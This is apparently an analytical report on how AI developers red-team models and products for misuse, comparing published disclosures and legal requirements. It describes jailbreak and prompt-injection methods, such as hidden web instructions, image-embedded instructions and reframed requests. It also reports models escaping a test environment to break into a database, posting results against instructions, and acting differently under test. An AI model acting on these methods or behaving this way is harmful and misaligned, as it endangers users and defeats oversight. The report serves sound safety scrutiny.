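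In its threat model, Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that worked once would be of little use. The company therefore had testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which get round the safeguards on most questions in a field and still produce detailed, accurate answers. The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material.

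In a public challenge, people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of the classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four needed an average of 50 hours, and at least 33 hours each.

Anthropic graded the answers by counting technical details that a version of the model without safeguards tended to give. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained fewer of these details than that version's answers, which Anthropic took as a sign that jailbreaks make a model less useful. On the eighth, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic describes the model without safeguards as consistently much better. Participants tended to move on once they reached the pass mark, so the comparison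 probably exaggerates how much a jailbreak degrades the answers.

Anthropic planned to release smaller classifiers than the ones used in the challenge. The smaller versions blocked fewer harmless questions, but the company acknowledged that they might be less robust. It tested the release candidate separately, with automated attacks.

- Staff applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, which gave about 10,000 test items. The classifiers blocked 99.7%.
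- On attacks saved from an earlier bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws, the new system scored 98.3% and the old one 93.1%. The old system had survived thousands of hours of red teaming without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, yet it missed about one in 14 of these attacks.
- The classifiers blocked everything from an internal trial about planning a biological attack, but only 64.6% and 72.3% of two public question sets. Those sets leave out the most hazardous material, so Anthropic didn't expect to block all of them.

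Red teamers and bounty hunters still found several jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them. In its quickest method, a language model writes many variations of a reported attack and staff retrain the classifier on them. To test this, staff took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, trained a classifier on the older half and tried it on the newer half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Staff could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, though putting it into service might take days. Retraining also raised wrongful blocks on one set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

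Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak would help a beginner. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had the protected model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, and the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. The jailbreak group got an extra day because of technical problems, which makes its poor result more convincing. But the groups were small, the trial covered only one jailbreak, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a good plan is much easier to produce than a virus.

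Anthropic concluded that the safeguards met its standard. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. Anthropic had both written the standard and decided how to interpret it. It took robustness to "persistent attempts" at misuse to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It was less confident about attackers who need only a little guidance.

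Anthropic also said it would review these points before putting an existing model into a new kind of product. Under that rule, a product like Wren would be reviewed again for misuse involving weapons, but not for stalking.

### GPT-Red and automated attacks

Fifty hours of a skilled person's time is expensive, and OpenAI has automated some of the work. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, earlier automated attackers tended to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that didn't work. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company trained specifically to attack other models.

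GPT-Red concentrates on prompt injection, which is a different problem from misuse. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent works against its user.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it attack a group of defending models in simulated tasks such as browsing and reading email. For each task, staff specified what GPT-Red could control, for example a banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new kinds of attack to keep earning rewards. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

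In a re-creation of a 2025 red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, an outside team found a very similar attack at about the same time, so real attackers could probably have found it too.

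Published failure rates for GPT-5.6 differ by a factor of up to 460. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. MIT Technology Review reports that, among some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6, compared with more than 90% on GPT-5. Both figures for GPT-5.6 can be correct, because the first is an average over all attempts and the second covers selected attacks. A company could therefore truthfully advertise the lower one.

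GPT-Red is still weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation or use images. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, called the results "very promising" but expects human expertise to remain important.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company also uses automated red teaming on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a product much like Wren. Wren's maker could use the same technique to find out whether a malicious web page can hijack Wren. This testing would not reveal the stalker's misuse, because he doesn't need to hijack an assistant that already does what he asks.

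Developers can also automate tests for misuse. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had built an automated system that met its goal of matching or exceeding the combined ability of its bug bounty participants to find jailbreaks. It compared the system with bug bounties held from April to September 2026 on its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

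### What one system card reports

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, describes an exercise in which participants used the model on difficult biology tasks. The figures below are as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Misuse area | Method | Reported number | What the number cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: time saved | Graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce the submissions without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | How long a team without the model would really take |
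| Biology: bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) | Participants gave their own opinion | 13 of 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model | Whether they were right |
| Biology: rare-earth scenario | Participants gave their own opinion | 14 of 16 said the same | Whether the model would help as much with a weapon |
| Biology: quality of the plans | Graders scored feasibility out of 10 | No report so far has scored above 3 | What the same people could do with months to improve a plan |

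These results measure capability, not how often the safeguards would stop someone. That matters because Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's next biology threshold, but asked what number would have shown that it had. Without that number, it's hard to judge how worrying the rise from 8.4 to 15 days is.

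### Why a refusal rate is not a chance of harm

For more common harms, companies often report how frequently a model responds appropriately. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* says that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky requests in tests on suicide and self-harm, up from 97.2% for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on these subjects.

A small failure rate can still mean many failures. If a model wrongly answers 0.1% of harmful requests and people send a million of them, it will answer 1,000. Some of the people who get answers will only be curious, and others could have found the same information elsewhere. If one in 100 used the answer to harm someone, there would be ten harmful acts. The same failure rate could therefore lead to ten scams, which would be bad, or ten attacks with a biological weapon, which could be a catastrophe.

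The rate is also a poor guide to how likely a person who keeps trying is to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker may learn from each refusal and do better than this, or may lose the account after 20 tries.

The measured failure rate also depends on the choice of test prompts. A company could halve the rate without making the model safer by doubling the size of the test with prompts that the model always refuses. A refusal is also sometimes the wrong response. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). It would score well on refusals but fail to direct a person in crisis towards help.

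### Testing whole conversations

The warning about refusals comes from Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026. It is a set of recommendations based on the company's own experience, not a controlled study, although some news coverage called it a research paper. It defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be.

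One of the main criticisms of pre-release testing concerns tests that use a single prompt. People often extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals a plan for a romance scam.

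Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user. The second model chooses each message based on the previous answer, so the conversation can develop differently each time the test runs. If the model under test gives an inappropriate answer at any point, it fails the whole conversation. This is stricter than grading each answer separately, and closer to what Wren's maker would need. AISI's fraud study provides some independent support for this approach, since the models in that study also gave more help when requests were split up.

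The method depends on good grading, and AI graders make mistakes. They may favour longer answers or models from their own developer, according to Business Standard, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic therefore recommends checking the graders against human experts.

It also recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty. If a model fails once in 1,000 test prompts, the observed failure rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 0.5%. Across a million harmful requests, that would mean more than 5,000 failures instead of 1,000.

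Tests are hard to make realistic. After incidents during its own tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, Ryan reports. That was a sensible precaution, but testers can't learn much about a browser assistant without internet access, so they would have to build a convincing imitation of the web. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

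### Reassurance or repair

Critics argue that red teaming has no agreed meaning and that companies use it to reassure the public. The first claim is well supported. Feffer and colleagues found no common standard in the exercises they compared, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concedes in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that the measurement of AI safety is "still relatively immature".

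The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which is about capability evaluations, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic claim their models are safe based on test results but usually don't explain why those results indicate safety. An explanation is needed because the models often seem to do well on the dangerous tasks. The post's author thinks good tests are better than nothing but doubts that they change many decisions.

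In a comment on the Claude 4 system card (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), nostalgebraist raises a more technical objection. If a company runs the same tests throughout training and keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the released model is bound to pass, and passing is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. The comment concerns tests of a model's own intentions, but the reasoning also applies to tests for misuse. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its near-perfect record against GPT-Red is weaker evidence than the same record against a new attacker would be. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by training its classifier on older attacks and testing it on newer ones.

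Red teaming finds faults that companies then repair, and this is the best reply to its critics. Anthropic's testers found the spam problem before launch, and the company changed the product. GPT-Red's early discovery led to a large fall in successful attacks of that type. These repairs are worthwhile even without an agreed definition of red teaming. They are weaker evidence that a product is safe, because a long list of repaired faults could come from thorough testing or from a badly made product.

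Some faults remain in models after release. In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals reported that it had asked released models from several developers, including Claude Opus 5.5, to identify targets for simulated autonomous weapons. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, no safety classifier blocked a request, and models that refused at first often complied when the testers presented the scenario differently. Anthropic called such use "very clearly against our rules" and agreed that the results were unacceptable. It said it had begun work on additional safeguards before Vals published, but customers were already using the model by then.

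## Which models and products are assessed

Developers report misuse tests for most of their flagship language models but for few of their other products. The public evidence therefore does not show that any developer tests every product, though some may run tests they do not report.

Much of the evidence comes from two surveys. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, compares how nine companies assess their flagship models. It uses evidence collected until 3 June 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had disclosed by the end of 2025 about 30 AI agents, products that carry out tasks with little supervision. Both surveys rely mainly on what companies publish or tell the researchers, so tests that companies ran but kept private do not appear in either.

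| Type of release | What developers have published about misuse | Position in |
|---|---|---|
| New flagship model | Detailed reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, test scores from xAI, no assessment from Z.ai | June 2026 |
| Numbered update | Usually a report of its own, sometimes with fewer tests or less detail | June 2026 |
| Smaller or cheaper model | Outside the scope of both surveys | – |
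| Agent or browser product | Safety tests of the agent itself for 4 of 30 prominent agents | December 2025 |
| Image or video product | Outside the scope of both surveys; individual accounts, such as OpenAI's of its outside testing since DALL-E 2 | – |
| Open-weight model | No misuse assessment from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral | June 2026 |
| Internal-only model | Policies and incident reports, but few test results | July 2026 |

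This pattern fits the risks that the safety frameworks cover. The newest and largest model is the most likely to help somebody make a weapon, so a company worried mainly about weapons will test it first. The risk of stalking depends much more on what a product such as Wren, the invented browser assistant, can access.

### Flagship models at six developers

The next table lists the flagship model that the institute examined at each of six developers. It includes Z.ai as its one Chinese developer because Z.ai answered the institute's survey, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

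| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Outside tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Tested; treated as High | Tested; treated as High | No results found | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tested; needs at least ASL-3 protections | Tested; roughly similar to Opus 4.6 | Tested in two scenarios | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tested; below the warning level | Tested; reached the warning level but not the risk threshold | Tested; below the warning level | Yes |
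| Meta, Muse Spark | Tested; high risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Tested; moderate risk | No separate results found | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Test scores without a risk level | Test scores without a risk level | Tests of the model's own deception and flattery | None specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No results found | One benchmark score, not part of a risk assessment | No results found | No, according to Z.ai |

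The amount of testing varies widely. OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.5 included 350 virology questions that the research group SecureBio had kept private, as well as tasks in which the model designed DNA sequences. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7. xAI compared Grok 4.1's scores on sets of test questions with other models' scores, but didn't say what level of risk Grok's scores implied.

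Seven outside experts graded this part of the companies' work. They gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and Z.ai an F, which on the institute's scale means no credible assessment. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify what companies told it and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice, so a low grade is stronger evidence about a company's disclosure than about its practices.

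The tests for manipulation vary most. Anthropic tested versions of its model trained not to refuse on two fictional campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to polarise a country. It concluded that a person would still have to direct most of the steps. Google DeepMind measured how far conversations with Gemini changed people's beliefs. OpenAI reported no manipulation tests, which is consistent with its view that monitoring after release works better against influence operations.

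Meta assessed ordinary crime more fully than most developers did, including fraud and scams in its cyber assessment. It concluded that Muse Spark did not materially change the threat from fraud and scams at scale. Meta also tested the Meta AI assistant alongside the underlying model, so part of its report covers the product people use.

The comparison has no column for stalking, harassment or sexual imagery, because the institute concentrated on severe risks. A company could have tested for all three and received no credit.

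Surveys also lag behind model releases. The institute used Grok 4.3 and GLM 5.1 for its outside safety benchmarks, but took the companies' own results from documents on Grok 4.1 and GLM-5. OpenAI has since followed GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When an update counts as a new model

Several of the flagships in the table are updates. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed Gemini 3.0 Pro, Opus 4.7 followed Opus 4.6, and Grok 4.1 followed Grok 4. The developers tested all three, but an update may get lighter testing than its predecessor.

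For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran controlled uplift trials, including one in which PhD-level experts tried to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. For Opus 4.7, it relied instead on expert red teaming, long tasks and automated tests. Readers who want to know how much Opus 4.7 helps a real person therefore have to infer it from tests of the model alone or from trials of an older model. Omitting the uplift trials may well have been sensible, since they are slow and Anthropic judged the two models to be similar in several respects.

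Google DeepMind distinguished new models from updated ones in its answers to the institute's survey, but it apparently used "new" in more than one way. It said that it considered Gemini 3.0 Pro, not 3.1 Pro, its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. Elsewhere in the survey, it linked to the document on Gemini 3.1 Pro as a description of the tests on its "last release of a new model".

Google DeepMind and outside testers both tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the company's cyber tests, the model improved on Gemini 3 Pro by enough to reach the company's warning level. The two models' assessments differ mainly in how they were documented. The model card for 3.1 Pro refers readers to the longer report on 3 Pro for details of the methods, so they have to assume that the company tested both models in much the same way.

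### Whether the tested version was the released one

A developer can keep training a model after running its final safety tests, so the institute asked companies whether the version they released was the one they had tested. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said it was. Z.ai's answer is of limited use because the company hasn't published what the evaluations were.

Google DeepMind said that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests. It selected the survey answer that it had described all such changes in the model's documentation, but its own explanation said that the model card for 3.1 Pro did not mention them. Future of Life Institute staff copied the selected answer into the evidence for the graders without pointing out the contradiction.

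The changes may have been as minor as Google DeepMind says. A small adjustment to the model's tone would probably not affect its knowledge of virology, though it might affect how readily the model refuses requests. Outsiders cannot judge what kind of changes were made without a description of them.

OpenAI's answer is uncertain. The evidence sheet records that OpenAI released the version of GPT-5.5 that it had tested. But in the appendix with the full survey, OpenAI's column contains Google DeepMind's reply, including the remarks about Gemini, probably because of an editing mistake. OpenAI did say elsewhere in the survey that outside testers had received both early versions and final launch candidates.

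### What prompts a new assessment

OpenAI wrote a governance framework to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promises to reassess the risk of models that fall under the EU's AI Act, and to update its report, if it has reasonable grounds to think that its earlier reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. It gives three examples: further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use or integration that materially increases the risk, and a serious incident.

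The example about integrations in OpenAI's framework comes closest to a product-by-product rule. Letting a model work inside a user's logged-in accounts is an integration, so OpenAI would have to consider whether a product like Wren raised the risk. But the framework covers only severe harm, so it would not cover stalking, even if Wren made stalking much easier.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. This is a decision about a document and need not involve a test. The company will consider an update unnecessary if any of these conditions holds:

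- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

Suppose OpenAI releases a model in January and improves it in May. In July, the company must decide whether its report needs an update. If it plans to launch a stronger model in early August, it doesn't have to update the report, even if customers keep using the older model until late December. This exception avoids work on a report that will soon matter less, but it depends on a planned launch that could be delayed.

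Under the first condition, OpenAI compares the model with its state at the last update of the report, so small improvements should eventually add up to a change that requires a new assessment. For example, five updates that each raise a model's score on a biology test by 10% would leave the final score about 61% higher than the original (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A company that compared each version only with the one before might never see a material change.

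Between full assessments, OpenAI may run "light touch" evaluations to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or its report needs an update. It might do so, for example, when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that the risk has materially changed. OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these evaluations, which leaves it a lot of discretion. If an outsider saw no light-touch result for an update, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had skipped the test or had run it and found nothing worth reporting.

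Anthropic's promise to review its safeguards for new kinds of product is closer to what Wren would need, but it covers only misuse involving weapons.

### Smaller and cheaper models

Testing a small model less can be reasonable. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products, gives the example of a request disguised in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and numbers. A large model may decode the request and comply, but a small model may be unable to decode it, so testing the small one for this attack would probably waste time. The team also notes that a small model may contain too little information about weapons to need tests for weapons-related misuse.

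In its tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the team found that the larger ones generally followed instructions better. This made them more helpful but may also have made them easier to manipulate with a carefully written prompt, so a smaller model can be safer in some respects even if nobody designed it to be.

None of this helps much with common crimes. A scammer needs fluent messages, and a stalker needs to search through many race results and club newsletters. Models that can do both are cheap enough to use thousands of times. The attackers Anthropic caught weren't using its most capable models, so a developer that tests only its most capable model for misuse will miss some of the models that criminals prefer.

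### Agents and browser products

Wren is in the group of products with the widest gap between what developers release and what they report. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could act with some independence, use tools and handle a variety of tasks. Each also had to be publicly available and either popular or made by a significant company. The 30 were 12 chat applications, 5 browser or computer agents and 13 tools for automating office work.

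Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information about each agent, and a colleague checked every entry. They used public documents and demonstrations but did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). Only four of the 30 agents (about 13%) had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. At most four therefore had published misuse tests of their own, and possibly fewer, since a company might have checked only whether a malicious web page could hijack the agent.

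Almost all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish system cards. The researchers left such information out because they wanted to know what each company had disclosed about its agent. Even when a small company builds on a well-tested model, the model's developer could not have tested the permissions, memory and account access that the company added later.

The sample consists of prominent products, so the 13% doesn't apply to all agents. Lesser-known agents may have even less documentation, but nobody can tell from these data. The survey's first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found a similar imbalance, with developers describing their agents' capabilities in ample detail but saying little about safety. The second edition used different criteria and covered fewer agents, so comparing the two editions' percentages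 would mean little.

Developers have made some product testing public, such as Anthropic's spam tests of its computer-use tool and OpenAI's automated attacks on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. Of the two, only Anthropic's tests looked for harm a customer might cause.

### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft has published the nearest thing to a product-by-product record. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's AI red team conducted more than 80 operations, covering more than 100 products, from 2021 to October 2024. The products include models and what the team calls systems, which are assistants, plug-ins and other applications or features that contain a model. Under that definition, Wren would count as a product even though its model was old.

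The team chooses what to attack by starting with a possible real-world harm and working backwards to how someone might cause it. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it. The same language model could help someone write fiction or summarise patient records, and the team regards the medical use as much riskier.

Testers of Wren would start with the harmful outcome, a man who has his former partner's current address, and work backwards. They would ask where the address could come from, which of those places Wren can read, and what the man would have to type. They would soon reach the social media account already open in his browser. A team that started with a list of known tricks for defeating refusals might never check that account.

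In one published case, the team tested whether a leading language model could run a telephone scam. Testers wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be harmed and gave it persuasion techniques. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could talk with a victim. This working demonstration showed that someone could build an automated scammer from readily available parts, but it didn't measure how many people would fall for it.

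In another case, testers examined a model that accepts both pictures and text. It usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when they placed the same kind of instruction on top of an image. A company that tested only typed requests would have overestimated the product's safety.

Other operations attacked whole applications. In one, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the application write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private data. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this weakness, because the functions and the data belonged to the application.

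Bullwinkel and colleagues work for Microsoft and describe their own team's results, so the paper is not an independent check. Calculating what share of Microsoft's AI products the hundred tested products represent would require the number of AI products and features the company launched over the same period. The red team identifies risks, but the people who build each product are responsible for dealing with them, so finding a problem does not guarantee that it will be fixed.

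Microsoft has tested individual applications as well as models, more than 100 times in a few years. The growing number of products made fully manual testing impractical, so its team built software called PyRIT to automate part of the work. This weakens the claim that product-level testing is impossible at scale, at least for companies with Microsoft's resources.

### Image and video products

Microsoft's picture case concerns images that people give a model as input. Products that generate images or video raise different problems, such as fake nudes and impersonation, and their public record is harder to assess. Neither survey covers these products as a group. OpenAI's use of outside testers since DALL-E 2 shows that a developer can test an image generator before launch, but we can't infer from one company how common such testing is.

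A language model's system card is a poor substitute for testing the products built on it. Suppose a company adds an image generator to a chatbot whose model has excellent scores in biology and cybersecurity. Those scores don't measure whether the generator will alter a photograph of a classmate to show them undressed. The chatbot may refuse a typed request for such a picture but still pass on a milder description that produces one. Testers have to examine the finished product's output, ideally with photographs of adults who have agreed to take part.

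### Open-weight models

The case for testing before release is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't monitor or withdraw private copies afterwards. Four companies in the Future of Life Institute survey routinely release open weights: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France. Yet they are the only companies in the survey without published misuse assessments.

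The Chinese companies may have done testing that outsiders don't see. Chinese rules require providers to complete security assessments before offering a generative AI service to the public, but companies can satisfy the authorities without publishing the results. According to the institute, though, no binding national rule explicitly covers the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. A Chinese developer could therefore have tested its model thoroughly for forbidden content without testing its knowledge of virology at all.

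AIR-Bench, an outside benchmark, uses 5,694 prompts to test for surveillance, privacy violations and many other kinds of misuse. A model's score is the share of requests it appropriately refused. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 94%, GPT-5.5 93%, Claude Opus 4.7 86%, DeepSeek's V4 Pro 78% and Mistral Large 40%. A company with no published assessment can evidently still produce a model that refuses most harmful requests.

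Those refusals matter less for an open-weight model because further training can remove them, as in the AI Security Institute's fraud study. For these models, it is more important to test what they can do after their refusals are removed, which the missing capability evaluations would have measured.

### Models that stay inside the company

Employees often use a model before the public can, and some models never reach the public. OpenAI's governance framework applies to such models only "in some cases", where it covers the risk that a model circumvents human oversight. OpenAI treats misuse by employees mainly as a security matter. It says it screens staff, looks for unusual activity and by default restricts what a running model can reach outside its test environment.

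Anthropic's policy deals with insiders more directly. The company has promised to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by both people and models. It also recommends that the industry enforce usage rules against all employees, including the chief executive, but has not committed to doing so itself. Meta promises to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use regularly and send summaries to the relevant authorities. The institute found no public plan from xAI for monitoring or controlling its internal models.

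OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that outsiders finished their safety tests of its latest flagship after the model was in broad use inside the company. It gave the same answer in the institute's winter 2025 survey. Meta appears to have been the only company to answer in 2026 that outside tests were finished before such use. OpenAI also runs its own tests, so its answer doesn't mean that staff used an untested model, but outsiders could not have warned against internal use before it began.

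OpenAI's reasoning changed between the two surveys. In the earlier one, it said that models at the Critical level, or forecast to reach it, would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no Critical models. In 2026 it said that internal use becomes a concern once a model reaches the lower level, High, in cybersecurity, "not because of misuse" but because such a model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research.

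Events soon supported that concern. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on the website GitHub. No user had asked for either action, so neither was misuse in the ordinary sense. But a model that can break into another company unprompted could presumably do so for a dishonest employee or someone who stole the model.

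OpenAI withdrew the model that had posted its results, improved the safeguards and then returned it to internal use. As Transformer points out, the company was not legally required to do any of this. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after publicly celebrating the same model's work in mathematics.

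## What the law requires before a release

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to test every product for misuse. The European rules come closest, calling for risk analysis and testing of the most advanced models before a release and again before some later changes. California, New York and Illinois mostly require large developers to write their own safety rules, follow them and publish summaries of the results. All of these laws focus on severe harm, so a company could comply with them all without checking whether Wren would help a stalker.

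| Instrument | Who and what it covers | Analysis before release | What the public sees | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models; the unit is the model | Risk scenarios, tests and a decision that the risk is acceptable | A summary, in some cases | The EU's AI Office and, usually, outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million; the unit is the model | Whatever the company's own framework prescribes | The framework, and a report on each new or substantially modified model | The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services |
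| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | The Attorney General and a new state office |
| Illinois' SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus information from audits | The Attorney General and, from 2028, independent auditors |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Six companies that signed | No legal duty | No legal duty | Outside auditors, by agreement |

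### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the Code of Practice sets out one way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with it. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it still has to meet the Act's obligations by other means.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, but warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

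The chapter applies to models, not to "AI systems", the Act's term for products such as Wren. But testers have to give the model the tools it is likely to have in use, including in products the company is only considering. If Wren's maker was already planning a browser assistant when it tested the underlying model, it should have tested the model with a browser.

Before a company puts a model on the market, it must identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and repeat the process. It must always consider four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, staff write scenarios of how the harm could come about, then estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate". The company also needs a safety margin, in case its tests understate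 the model's capabilities or someone defeats the safeguards.

The Code requires testing teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A member could show this with a PhD or equivalent experience, a widely used test they designed, or three years of relevant work. Testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must be at least as good at getting results from it as the people who might misuse it. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum, but a company would find it hard to defend allowing its testers only three days.

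Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies when a company can't find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Its benchmark scores can be at most slightly higher, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This exception could cover many cheaper models and minor updates. The company decides whether a model qualifies, but must justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

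A company should send the AI Office a full report by the day it launches a model. The report must explain why the company accepts the risk and include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Customers could be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees the complete results.

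The public gets much less. Companies have to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. They don't have to publish one for a model in the "similarly safe or safer" group.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and reviews the results before deciding to release a model. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test.

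A company violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. This makes existing promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a company that promises 20 biology tests has more opportunities to violate the law than one that promises two.

The framework has to address only "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's governance framework uses similar figures. The incident must also involve one of three things:

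- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

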